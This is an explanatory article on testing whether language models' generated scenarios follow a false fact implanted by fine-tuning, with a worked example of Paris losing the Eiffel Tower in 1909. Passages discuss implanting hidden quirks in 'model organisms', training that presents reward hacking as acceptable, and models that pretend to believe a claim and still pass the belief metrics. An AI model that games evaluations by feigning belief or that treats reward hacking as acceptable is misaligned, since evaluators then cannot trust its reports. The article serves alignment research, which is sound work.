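# Counterfactual history as a test of language models: whether generated scenarios follow an injected false fact

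## What the test asks and where the idea came from

A language model is a program that writes by predicting, a fragment at a time, what text is likely to come next. Counterfactual history can test what such a model has absorbed. An experimenter gives the model a false statement about the world, then asks for a longer text that the statement should affect, such as a news report, a diary or a forecast. The false statement is the *injected fact*, the true statement it contradicts is the *actual fact*, and the longer text is a *generated scenario*. If the scenarios fit a world where the injected fact is true, the change reached the knowledge the model uses when it writes. If they instead revert to the real world, the model learned little more than the statement itself.

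In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the false claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Repeating the new temperature would have proved very little, so they also asked the model to write code for a smart oven, build a web page with a sample recipe, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The maintenance question doesn't mention baking temperature, but the heat an oven runs at affects how long it lasts, so a model that applies the injected fact might give a different estimate.

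In a historical version, the injected fact is about an event, such as a treaty that was never signed or an invention that never arrived. The experimenter might ask for a newspaper from fifty years later, which gives the actual fact many more places to reappear. They measure the *follow rate*, the share of scenarios that agree with the injected fact, and give the same requests to the *unmodified model*, the model before the injection. The follow rate is hard to interpret without that baseline. Slocum and colleagues found that their unmodified model already agreed with some of the false claims about recent events because those claims were plausible.

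### What training and prompting change

A language model begins as a very large array of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, developers have it guess each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, while an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to improve the guesses. The model learns facts because they help it guess, not because anyone enters them one by one. For example, it learns the usual temperature for baking a cake because this helps it predict recipes, oven manuals, cookery columns and complaints about burnt cakes. Most of these texts take the temperature for granted without stating it. An injected false fact about the temperature would conflict with what the model learned from all of them.

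Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, selected body of text. It changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. Companies fine-tune to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. An experimenter can also fine-tune a model to inject a fact. One method, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), trains the model on thousands of machine-written documents that take the fact for granted.

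Prompting does not change a model's weights. The prompt is the text a model is given before it starts to write, and it acts through the model's activations, the temporary numbers the network computes as it processes that text. A false fact stated only in the prompt has no effect once the prompt is removed, and the model's pretrained knowledge stays the same.

### What "believes" can mean here

To judge whether the fine-tuned model now believes that cakes bake at 450°F, researchers can examine the text it produces and its activations. They disagree about how much either can establish.

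*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) judges a belief attribution by whether it helps predict what the model does, and leaves open whether a belief also requires a particular internal state. It concedes that a sceptic could accept all of its results and still deny that models believe anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) is stricter and proposes four criteria that an internal representation must meet before it is useful to call it a belief. Models may contain no such representation, in which case the word "belief" would explain much less.

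Slocum and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence under the name *belief depth*, the degree to which an injected fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They examine generality (whether the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it), robustness (whether the model still treats the fact as true after argument and self-scrutiny), and whether the activations for the injected fact resemble those for true statements.

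Generated scenarios mainly test generality, and a modest sense of "believes" is enough for that. In this sense, a model believes the baking claim if its recipes, oven code and budgets are what we would expect from someone who thought the claim was true. However, a model that is only pretending to believe the claim can write the same recipes, so this sense of the word doesn't rule out pretence.

### Airplanes without an industrial revolution

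The idea for the test came from a far more ambitious plan. In 2022 several people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, were asking whether a good enough text predictor could do alignment research for them. *Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed prompting a model for a document from a different history. The prompt describes a world that bans research on machine-learning capabilities in the year 2000, controls any chip with more than 10,000 transistors, and spends 2% of GDP on alignment, all for two thousand years. In the year 4000 researchers produce a textbook with proofs that its methods work, and checking it takes another century. The prompt ends where the textbook begins, and the model has to write the textbook.

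The plan requires a model that can stay consistent with the described world for the length of a book. Jermyn assumed such a model existed for the sake of argument, and admitted that the plan depended heavily on that assumption.

Jermyn dropped the idea in a July 2022 follow-up. Suppose the prompt alters history so that the industrial revolution never happens. A model that leans too heavily on its training data, which is full of airplanes, might write a history in which the world industrializes some other way and still has airplanes. Such histories are few and far-fetched, and a model confined to them could go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. That is a problem if the model is meant to write a safety textbook.

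Jermyn responded by giving up on alternative pasts. The follow-up assumes that a model can extend the record it was trained on into various futures but cannot rewrite that record, so every condition must concern something that happens after the training data ends. A premise about next year need not contradict anything in the training text, whereas a world without an industrial revolution contradicts a great deal of it, including texts that never mention industry, such as a novel with a railway station in it or an airport weather report. Jermyn therefore turned to much smaller changes than two thousand years of different history, such as a US ban on exporting chip designs, which might delay advanced AI by a few years.

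One partial solution was to train a model only on text from before the counterfactual history diverges from the real one. Jermyn thought that a cut-off before the internet would probably leave too little text. That objection is weaker now. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, mentions a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, though keeping later knowledge out of it proved difficult.

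*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a post from the same week as Jermyn's follow-up, described the pull of the training data as an advantage rather than a defect, because a model that stays close to the world of its training text gives likely answers. Asked for a scene with a lot of paperclips, such a model describes somebody buying them at a shop, whereas a relentless optimizer might start converting everything into paperclips. The post also predicted that strong models would follow a premise through in detail. Given the last public broadcast before an asteroid strike, a strong model should account for how society would change before the strike and when communications would fail.

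The two expectations can both be right, for different premises. A premise about a single future asteroid does not contradict the training data. But in 2022 both authors relied on argument, and neither ran an experiment to measure how far a real model would follow an altered past.

### The textbook with seven dimensions

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list the experiment among open problems, under the question of how well pretrained models generalize to counterfactuals. They suggest taking a passage close to one the model saw in training, changing something in it, and seeing how the continuation varies as the altered passage moves further from the original. Ideally, the passage should be on a subject where someone knows what the correct continuation looks like. Their example is an excerpt from an electromagnetism textbook with the number of spatial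 dimensions changed to seven.

Physics suits this because the consequences can be calculated. The influence of an electric charge spreads over a sphere around it, and in *d* dimensions the surface of a sphere of radius *r* grows as *r*^(*d*−1). The field therefore weakens as 1/*r*^(*d*−1), which is an inverse-square law in three dimensions and an inverse sixth power in seven. Doubling the distance in the altered, seven-dimensional space cuts the field to a sixty-fourth of its strength, compared with a quarter in ordinary space.

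Other consequences require more than changing an exponent. A magnetic field has one component for each pair of spatial directions, or *d*(*d*−1)/2 in *d* dimensions. In three dimensions that makes three components, which is why textbooks can draw the field as an arrow. In seven dimensions the field has 21 components, so an arrow can no longer represent it.

Hubinger and colleagues named three things the model might do with such a prompt, and left room for others.

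The model might ignore the change and continue with the real textbook, including the inverse-square law. This is *reversion*, in which the scenario returns to the actual fact even though the injected fact rules it out. Jermyn's airplanes are an example of reversion in a counterfactual history.

The model might instead write science fiction in which the seven dimensions are a feature of the story. This response is called *treating the premise as fiction*.

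The third possibility is that the model works out the altered physics and writes the inverse sixth power, which is called *following*. A long text can also follow only partly, giving the right exponent on one page and wrongly showing the magnetic field as an arrow on the next.

Their account of prompting helps to explain why all of these are live possibilities. On their view a pretrained model has something like a probability distribution over the ways the world could be and the texts it could produce. A prompt is a piece of evidence, and the model infers what sort of world would have produced it. Written out as an idealization (no one need suppose that a network carries out this sum explicitly), the probability of a continuation is

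P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(continuation | source, prompt) × P(source | prompt)

where the sum runs over possible sources of the prompt, and

P(source | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | source) × P(source).

Possible sources for the altered textbook include a real textbook with a misprint, a novel, and a serious treatment of physics in seven dimensions. A model that treats the text as a misprinted textbook reverts to the true fact, and one that treats it as a novel writes fiction. The model follows the false fact only if it treats the text as a serious treatment of seven-dimensional physics.

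The second formula also suggests why a less plausible premise should be harder to inject through a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a user can condition a model only on observations, never on facts. A prompt stating that the industrial revolution never happened is evidence only that a text containing that statement exists. Real novels and exam questions contain such statements, and they are much more probable sources of the text than a planet that never industrialized.

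Some early evidence suggested that models read unlikely premises in this way. Hubinger and colleagues asked one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But the results were inconsistent. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it did not treat snow in New York in July as a sign that an article was fake. Hubinger and colleagues concluded only tentatively that the model treated text about the future as fiction, and models have changed a great deal since.

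They suggested adding more evidence to the prompt. A post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" could easily be an April Fools' joke, so the prompt should make that explanation less likely by showing that the post did not go up on April 1st, that it was still there on other days, and that technical analyses of it appeared elsewhere.

Fictional scenarios are hard to score. A model may get every exponent right in a story set in seven dimensions, which the follow rate counts as a success, yet return to three dimensions when asked a plain question about physics. Fine-tuning partly avoids this problem because the experimenter can leave the injected fact out of the scenario prompt, as in the question about bakery maintenance, so the prompt contains no odd premise that the model could treat as fiction.

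Counterfactual history has no answer key, a problem the textbook was chosen to avoid. Nobody can calculate what London would look like today without an industrial revolution, so an experimenter has to rely mostly on checking for things the injected fact rules out. A scenario with an airliner flying over that London, for example, is about as clearly wrong as a counterfactual history can be.

### Who wants the answer, and what exists so far

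Some alignment experiments depend on a model believing a falsehood, so people who build alignment evaluations want to know whether it does. Slocum and colleagues, for example, describe implanting false beliefs to build "model organisms", models deliberately given a hidden quirk so that others can practise finding it. If the model merely recites what it was told, its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act on something it believed. The question also affects how researchers use terms such as "deception". As *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* points out, deception means *knowingly* misleading someone, so the label is useful only if a model's beliefs predict its behaviour.

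Historians and literary scholars have a different motive. They cannot rerun the twentieth century without James Joyce, as Wilkens puts it, but a model that followed an altered past would let them try something similar.

In the full test, researchers inject a false event into a model, have it write long scenarios in which the event matters, score whether the scenarios follow the event or revert to real history, and compare the results with those from the unmodified model. No published study appears to do all of this, under this name or another, so the evidence comes from studies that each run a part. Slocum and colleagues inject false facts and do much of the scoring, but they use isolated facts, and tasks such as recipes and estimates rather than histories.

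*The Illusion of What If* (2026) grades answers to what-if questions, with the premise given in the prompt. Its rules cap an answer's average score at 6 if the answer drifts from the premise, and at 4 if it never directly addresses the premise. This is close to scoring for reversion, but it tests how well a model reasons from a supposition, without changing the model's own knowledge. In *From Script to Stage* (2025), the experimenters made a simulated Kennedy take a hard line throughout a thirteen-day crisis with the Soviet Union, and the simulation ended in limited military clashes. In this one case, then, an instruction pushed a simulated history away from the recorded one. The result doesn't show whether a fact trained into the weights would do the same. Wilkens, who would have the most direct use for a model trained this way, leaves full counterfactual simulation to future work.

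## Choosing the false fact and listing what should follow from it

The experimenter first chooses a false fact to inject and works out what should follow from it. These two tasks conflict, because the facts that test a model hardest contradict much of its training text, and a world where such a fact is true may be so strange that nobody can say what a scenario set there should contain.

### Four classes of fact

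Slocum and colleagues injected 24 false facts, which they sorted into four classes by roughly how hard each would be to implant.

One class covers events after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends. An example is the claim that in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The training data can't contradict this, so the model has no actual fact to revert to. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, reuse the four classes for about 10,000 facts and note that after-cutoff events leave the model "no prior to overcome". A scenario that follows such a claim shows that the model can learn and use something new, but not whether it can overwrite a fact it learned in training.

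The after-cutoff facts include the claims that the unmodified model already tended to accept. Slocum and colleagues had started from surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so a version in which the event never happened could seem more likely than the truth. When asked directly, the unmodified model declined to answer about half the time because the events came after its cutoff, and the scores exclude those refusals. One of the five facts in this class may be true, because the paper's summary of it describes an attack on Minnesota state lawmakers on June 14, 2025, which did take place.

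For false events *before* the cutoff, the example is that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf, a breakaway tour, in 2022. Johnson in fact joined, and the training data contains reports of it, so the model does have a fact to overwrite here, though few texts on other subjects depend on where Johnson plays. A better choice for scenarios is the claim that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022, triggering a six-week ban, since this should affect later stories about clinics and elections. Success with this class shows that a method can replace a recent fact that few other texts depend on, but it is weak evidence that the method can replace a fact that thousands of texts depend on.

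*Subtle* falsehoods are technical claims that sound plausible until someone inspects them. Slocum and colleagues use the claims that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air and that children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four. The unmodified model may not have reliably learned the actual fact. If its answers about how Roman concrete repairs itself are vague, a scenario with methane in it may show only that the training filled a gap. The experimenter should therefore test the unmodified model on the actual fact first.

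*Egregious* falsehoods conflict with basic scientific or historical knowledge. The nine in the study include an inverse cube law of gravity, the 450°F cake, and the claim that Western intelligence made up the Berlin Wall and that nobody built it until late 1989. These falsehoods contradict the most training text, so a scenario that follows one is the best evidence of overwriting. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the claim and still treat it as too absurd to use. The claims also vary widely in how much else they would change. The cake claim mostly changes a recipe, whereas another claim, that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places, would make every calculation unreliable.

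The class labels are only a rough guide to what a particular model already believes. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on the same kind of training, lists the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024 among its egregious facts. The post measures belief with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Before the false-fact training, the probe gave this claim a probability of 0.94 in a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and 0.85 in one with 8 billion.

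Measuring prior plausibility directly is safer. When Slocum and colleagues asked the unmodified model to rate each claim from 1 to 10, the ratings only weakly predicted how well the injection would work. The probability the model gave to the false answer in two-option questions was a much better predictor, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most of their measures (*r*² near 0.6).

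Some evidence from related work suggests that adding facts and overwriting them are different problems. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. They concluded that such documents steer later learning predictably when they insert new associations, but unpredictably when they must override existing ones. The parallel is loose because they studied an attitude rather than an event, but their result is a reason not to assume that a method that works on facts about events after a model's training cutoff will also work on earlier ones.

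### What a single sentence leaves open

Suppose the injected fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues ask whether the length of a year on Earth would then change, or whether some mechanism would keep it the same. A short calculation shows that the claim alone doesn't determine the answer.

Treat the Sun and the Earth as points, and the Earth's orbit as a circle of radius *r*. An inverse cube pull produces an acceleration of *k*/*r*³, where *k* sets its strength. A circular orbit that takes time *T* requires an acceleration of 4π²*r*/*T*². Setting the two equal gives

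*T* = 2π*r*² / √*k*.

The injected fact fixes the exponent but not *k*. If *k* keeps the Sun's pull on the Earth at its present strength, the Earth's year stays at 365 days, but a year on Mars grows from 1.9 Earth years to 2.3. If *k* instead keeps objects at the Earth's surface falling as they do now, the Sun's pull on the Earth becomes about 23,000 times weaker and the Earth's year lasts about 150 of our years. Neither orbit would survive for long, because under an inverse cube pull a slight push sends a planet drifting away or spiralling into the Sun. So a scenario with a 365-day year might be a reversion, or the model might have assumed the first value of *k*.

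Slocum and colleagues deal with this by writing a *universe context*, a several-paragraph description of a world in which the injected fact is true. It gives background, supporting reasons and some of the implications, and a language model later writes the training documents from it. The context can specify what happens to the year. It also makes the claim more believable than a bare assertion, and lets the experimenter inject a claim too complicated to state in one sentence. Sutradhar and Roger also pair each false fact with a matching true one, which shows explicitly what a text would contain if it reverted to the truth.

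However, a universe context can specify too much. Whatever it states will probably appear in the training documents, so a model that repeats it later may only have memorized it. *Held-out consequences*, which follow from the injected fact but which the experimenter has kept out of the documents, are more informative test items. A sensible rule is for the context to answer questions that have several reasonable answers and omit those that have only one, since the model should be able to infer that answer.

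### Which consequences are usable

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives a simple condition. Let *R* be the injected fact and *B* a statement that might follow from it. Then *B* is usable if

P(*B*) < P(*B* | *R*) < 1.

That is, *R* has to make *B* more probable than it is on its own, but not certain. For the new dwarf planet, one such *B* was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. Requiring that *B* not be certain rules out restatements of *R*, and the post's author also checked the list by hand to remove them.

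P(*B*) needs to start low enough to have room to rise. The 3-billion-parameter model gave the dwarf-planet consequences an average probability of 0.82 before the injection, so even a perfect injection could hardly have raised them. A scenario test estimates P(*B*) as the share of the unmodified model's scenarios in which *B* holds.

The post pairs each consequence with its negation, in this case that schools had *not* updated their curricula. If *R* makes *B* more probable, it must make the negation less probable, so a model that simply assigns a higher probability to every statement about planets would fail this check. The post also includes unrelated statements, such as one about how long sloths can hold their breath, whose probabilities should not change.

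Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) presented an earlier, short-range form of the test in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Rome, country, Italy. Changing one fact forces changes in others. They call this the *ripple effect* of the change, and the number of facts affected its *severity*. Moving Rome to France is severe because the Colosseum moves too and the city's language presumably changes, whereas giving the musician Prince an extra sibling affects far fewer facts.

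The benchmark tests facts no more than two links away from the edit. If Prince gains a brother, Nicholas Carminowe, then Carminowe must gain Prince as a sibling. The edited model should also give the profession of Prince's new sibling, name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (who is Prince), and give the same answers when the question uses Prince's full name. Two other kinds of question check that the edit has not damaged other facts. Prince's real sister should still be his sibling, and his mother should be the same person as before.

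Cohen and colleagues tested three methods of changing a particular fact by altering a model's weights. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%, but the models are now very old, and the comparison between famous and obscure subjects is more useful today. With one method and one model, accuracy on questions about a fact's logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because edits to popular subjects have more consequences.

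In samples of the failures, the edited models gave the original answer only 10% to 32% of the time. In the rest, they avoided the question or gave a new wrong answer. The list of consequences therefore needs to specify what would count as a reversion, since a scenario can fail to follow the injected fact without reverting to the actual one.

### How far the consequences reach, and for whom

RippleEdits takes its answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts, but counterfactual history has no such answer key. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems with changing facts in models. Many come from philosophy, where philosophers have not agreed, after decades of debate, on how a rational person should revise their beliefs.

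The most serious problem for counterfactual history is how far the consequences of a false fact reach. Hase and colleagues imagine convincing a model that the moon is made of cheese. The history of the solar system would have to change, and so might the history of the Apollo missions. Perhaps the astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. Nobody knows what a well-informed person who believed the moon was cheese would say. Hase and colleagues point out that the most demanding edits would be the most useful for testing a method, but their correct results are also the hardest to state.

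Even a modest change to the facts can lead to several different scenarios. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be little reason to prefer one of the many other possible addresses. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to ours, but it is often unclear which world that is. Hase and colleagues observe that this problem is common for claims of the form "it is not the case that X". Counterfactual history makes many such claims because it often begins by supposing that a real event didn't happen.

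People may also disagree about how strongly one fact supports another. Learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should change our estimate of the chance that it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. If half of them give a low number and half a high one, the average matches nobody's opinion. Testing only whether P(*B* | *R*) > P(*B*) avoids some of this difficulty because experts then need to agree only on the direction of the change. But the direction can also depend on a person's other beliefs, so Hase and colleagues recommend checking a model's background beliefs before calling its conclusion irrational.

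It is also unclear whose belief the experimenter is changing. A language model learns from text by many authors who contradict one another, and on one view it has no beliefs of its own and only simulates authors who do. An injected fact might then attach to only some of the simulated authors, which would explain why it appears in one kind of text but not another. Hase and colleagues think that later training, which rewards models for truthful and consistent answers, may give them something closer to a single set of beliefs, but nobody knows how far this goes. When an injected fact fails to spread, the cause may be the injection method, the model's general inability to stay consistent, or its imitation of its training data.

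This problem is hard to avoid in long scenarios because the model has to write as somebody. It might, for example, apply the injected fact when writing as a guidebook writer but not as a soldier writing home. An experimenter can at least detect this by testing the same consequence with several kinds of author.

Hase and colleagues responded by building an artificial world small enough for the correct answers to be calculated. They generated sentences about named people and places using dependencies they had set themselves, so that someone who attended a school of architecture was likely, but not certain, to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate exactly how probable each related statement should be after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the correct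 ones. This method provides exact answers to test against, but only for a world with ten kinds of relation and little or no history.

### Paris without the Eiffel Tower

For real history, the practical compromise is to pick a fact that the model knows extremely well but that is easy to imagine being false. For example, the injected false fact could be that *Paris dismantled the Eiffel Tower in 1909, when its twenty-year permit ran out*.

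This nearly happened. The tower opened in 1889 with a permit for only twenty years, after which it was supposed to come down, according to the Paris airports' website Extime. Gustave Eiffel saved it by promoting it as a radio mast. According to *The Eiffel Tower*, a page on the French government site Chemins de mémoire, it had a radio link with military bases around Paris by 1903 and a permanent radio station from 1906. The city did get rid of other exhibition buildings, and in 1906 it decided to demolish the vast Gallery of Machines, which was from the same exhibition as the tower.

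The injected fact is egregious by Slocum and colleagues' definition, since it contradicts something almost everyone knows. But it only requires the city to have kept to its original plan, so it is much easier to reason about than their Berlin Wall claim, which requires decades of faked evidence.

The universe context has to explain why radio didn't save the tower. During the First World War, the tower's station intercepted enemy messages and relayed warnings of zeppelin raids, so removing it might change the war and almost anything afterward. The context could say that the army moved its transmitter to another site in 1908, where it did the same work, and that the city turned the tower's site into gardens and never built a replacement. It should not mention guidebooks, the German occupation, modern tourism or the city's finances, because the held-out consequences come from these topics.

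| Generated scenario | What the injected fact rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A 1925 guidebook to Paris | The tower as a sight to visit, with prices or opening hours | Whether the book mentions that it once stood there |
| Captions for photographs of occupied Paris, 1940–44 | The tower in the background | Which landmarks the photographers chose instead |
| A three-day itinerary for a tourist today | A trip up the tower, or dinner with a view of it | How the visitor spends the time |
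| An estimate of the city's yearly income from visitors | Ticket sales at the tower | Whether fewer people visit Paris |

The scenarios are ordered from most to least closely related to the false fact. The guidebook is close to a direct question, because it describes what there is to see in Paris sixteen years after the demolition. The captions require the model to apply the fact to images from another period, including the well-known photograph of Hitler in front of the tower in June 1940. The itinerary contains no historical cue, and the tower is among the first things most writing about visiting Paris would suggest.

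The income estimate is the most distant consequence and the least certain. Someone who thinks people visit Paris mainly for its museums would expect little change, while someone who thinks the tower made the city famous would expect a large fall. An estimate that includes ticket sales at the tower would be a clear reversion. A lower total is only weak evidence that the scenario follows the false fact, and an experimenter would have to compare many estimates with those from the unmodified model to detect the drop.

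The tower's absence is useful evidence only in texts where the tower would otherwise have appeared. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model following the injected fact leaves the tower out of 99% of its itineraries, while the unmodified model leaves it out of 10%. An itinerary without the tower is then about ten times as likely to come from the model that follows the fact. In a diary about a wet afternoon in Lyon, both models would leave the tower out nearly every time, so its absence wouldn't help distinguish them.

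Some scenarios should still include the tower, such as a visitor's letter from the Paris exhibition of 1900 or a history of the 1889 exhibition. If the tower disappears from these too, the model has probably learned to avoid mentioning it instead of learning that it was demolished in 1909.

A similar claim about a more obscure structure would be a weaker test. Paris also built the Grande Roue, a 96-metre Ferris wheel, for the 1900 exhibition, and workers dismantled it between 1920 and 1922. An experimenter could inject the claim that the city dismantled the wheel in 1909 as well. But far less text mentions the wheel, and hardly any of that text depends on when the wheel came down. A model might easily accept the new date and give it correctly when asked. However, the unmodified model would rarely put the wheel in a story set in 1912 anyway, so leaving it out would show almost nothing about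 whether the new date had replaced the old one.

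## Writing the scenario prompts and scoring what comes back

### Fixing the tasks before the documents exist

After listing the expected consequences of the missing Eiffel Tower, the experimenter should write all the test prompts before anyone writes a training document. Otherwise a held-out consequence may slip into the documents, and the model could then repeat it from memory.

Guidebooks can appear in the training documents even if the universe context omits them, because the language model that writes the documents can also infer consequences of the false fact. If it has to produce thousands of varied texts about a Paris that lost its tower in 1909, some will probably be travel columns. The experimenter therefore needs the finished list of held-out consequences to filter the documents.

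A keyword search will find passages that are obviously too close to a held-out consequence, and a check that Sutradhar and Roger used for another purpose might find more. To keep their test facts distinct from their training facts, they rejected any test fact whose cosine similarity to a training fact was above 0.85. (This measure compares texts as lists of numbers, and near-identical texts score close to 1.) The same check could compare passages with the held-out consequence, though it would need a suitable threshold.

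A universe context can easily include a consequence that the model should have to infer, as one task in Slocum and colleagues shows. The false fact is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices set by Fibonacci ratios, an effect called "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring" in the universe context. The context also includes the claims that high-frequency trading firms already build the effect into their algorithms and that a Swiss hedge fund improved its predictions by 23% this way. The test task is to improve a high-frequency trading algorithm. The trained model wrote the effect into its code, so it carried the claim from prose into programming, but it didn't have to infer that trading firms would want this because that was already in the context.

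It helps to test both consequences that appear in the training documents and consequences that don't. An experimenter could write a set of comparable consequences, put a random half into the documents and hold out the rest. If the model follows the injected fact much more often on the half it trained on, memory explains a good part of its score. Fixing the tasks early also stops the experimenter from later picking the ones the model happens to pass.

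### Keeping the fact out of the prompt

A scenario prompt should give the model a chance to use the injected fact but should not state the fact itself. If the prompt says that the Eiffel Tower came down in 1909, the unmodified model can describe Paris without the tower just by following the prompt, and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the training.

Hints in the prompt cause a milder version of the same problem. The trading task includes the hint that human traders "seem to cluster orders around certain percentage-based retracement levels", which gives away most of the false claim except its name. Real traders also use Fibonacci levels, and when Slocum and colleagues gave a similar task to a model in which a different editing method had failed to implant the claim, the model still proposed calculating those levels. Only the invented name and research therefore distinguish a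 model that learned the claim from one that didn't.

Sutradhar and Roger used the false claim that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. One of their questions asks for an itinerary for Canada's capital that takes account of climate, terrain and altitude. Visitors to Ottawa don't normally need advice about altitude, so the wording hints at the false fact. Another question, about a false report of thickening Antarctic ice, begins "How would this affect", where "this" refers to the false fact. That does little harm in their experiment, because the prompt already includes the fact. In a test of fine-tuned knowledge, the unmodified model would have no information about what "this" refers to.

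The simplest precaution is to run every prompt on the unmodified model first and keep those where it often mentions the standing tower without being asked. The prompts also shouldn't presuppose the actual fact. Asking for the tower's opening hours implies that it is standing, which challenges the injected belief and is a useful but different test.

### From multiple choice to open scenarios

The tasks in use differ mainly in how far they take the model from the injected fact.

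*Direct questions* are about the fact itself, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is still standing. Multiple-choice versions are easy to score because they need no judge, but their options expose the model to the false answer.

In *downstream tasks*, the model does practical work to which the fact is relevant. Slocum and colleagues make these tasks realistic. Their trading task, for example, comes with five software tools and four requirements. For the tower, the model might write an app that recommends places to watch the sunset in Paris.

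*Causal implications* are questions about something the fact would directly affect. For the 450°F cake, Slocum and colleagues ask about temperature-related safety procedures in commercial bakeries. For the Fibonacci claim, they ask whether a finance degree should require courses in psychology and neuroscience.

*Fermi estimates* are rough calculations of an unknown quantity from several guessed ones. In one task, the trained model had to estimate the yearly tuition income of graduate programmes that combine behavioural psychology with quantitative finance. It multiplied 14 programmes by 68 students by $64,350 and got about $61 million. It used the Fibonacci claim only to explain why students wanted such courses, and the total might have been about the same without it. The experimenter should therefore decide beforehand whether to score the number or the reasoning.

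*Open scenarios* leave the most for the model to decide. A researcher might ask for a week's diary by a visitor to Paris in the summer of 1937, without directing the model to the tower.

A test needs several of these types, partly because a model that succeeds on prompts close to the injected fact may fail on more distant ones. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' views shifted less on questions further from the training topics, though the shift still affected results on a downstream test of gender bias. These findings concern opinions, and facts may generalize differently.

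Failure on one type of prompt can also mislead. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that a model could produce a newly learned fact for one form of request but not another, and that changing the context alone could recover it. These experiments used tightly controlled training, so the effect may be weaker or messier with natural text. Still, a model that gets the diary wrong may have learned about the demolition but fail to use it when writing diaries.

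The set also needs controls, such as the scenes from 1900. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, the 3-billion-parameter model consistently spread the change to related beliefs, but it also shifted unrelated ones. The 8-billion-parameter model shifted unrelated beliefs less but didn't always spread the change to related ones. Without the unrelated items, the smaller model would have looked clearly better.

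### Four metrics and a model told to pretend

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) proposed four measures of belief, and Slocum and colleagues reuse three of them. A program generates the questions from two universe contexts, one for the injected fact and one for the actual fact.

- *MCQ Knowledge* is a multiple-choice question with four options, one of which matches the injected fact. The actual fact may not be among them. Even the unmodified model beats the 25% expected from guessing, because the wording sometimes suggests the answer.
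- *MCQ Distinguish* offers the injected fact and the actual fact as competing options.
- *Open-Ended Belief* is a free question about the topic. A judge model decides which of the two facts the answer agrees with.
- *Generative Distinguish* shows the model both universe contexts and asks it to reason about which is more likely to be true. Slocum and colleagues call this Context Comparison.

The metrics differ in whether the question makes the model consider that the fact might be fake, and whether the model can reason before answering. Wang and colleagues consider Generative Distinguish the most stringent, and its results can conflict with those of the others. For example, after they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on an inverse cube law of gravity, the model used the false law to solve a physics problem but recognized the true law when it saw both accounts side by side.

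The questions for all four metrics are about the injected fact itself, so none of them is a scenario test. The metrics also don't reliably distinguish belief from pretence. One researcher repeated the experiment by training Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents built around the claim that honey spoils quickly, with about 50 questions for each metric, and compared it with the unmodified model given only a prompt. When the prompt just stated the honey claim, the unmodified model did badly on every metric except MCQ Knowledge. When the researcher added ten examples of answers that went along with blatant falsehoods, such as Alexis de Tocqueville having been the first US president, it beat the fine-tuned model on all four. When it was simply told to pretend that the claim was true, it scored 100% on all four, and it stayed at or near 100% when the researcher combined that instruction with a warning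 about false training or with the true account.

Slocum and colleagues got a different result with almost the same instruction. Their pretending model did well on open questions and on MCQ Distinguish, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinize its own reasoning. The facts differed, and the exact wording of the challenge may have too. This kind of challenge seems to expose pretence only in some cases.

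Researchers can test a model without telling it to pretend, and it will usually answer a straight question from what it knows. The researcher who ran the honey experiment accepted this for ordinary models. The problem comes when people use the metrics to improve a method of injecting facts. A method that teaches the model to play along would score as well as one that changes what it believes, so the developers would have no reason to prefer the second.

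The same researcher looked for questions that would make a model stop pretending, and tried ones where playing along would hurt someone. The new injected fact was that bleach is an effective sports drink, and the questions came from users who were about to drink it. No version of the model scored above about 20%, and the version told to pretend scored highest. The fine-tuned model had also done badly on the two metrics that require a written answer, so it may never have learned the claim properly. The idea is appealing, but this experiment didn't test it fairly.

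### Follows, reverts or unclear

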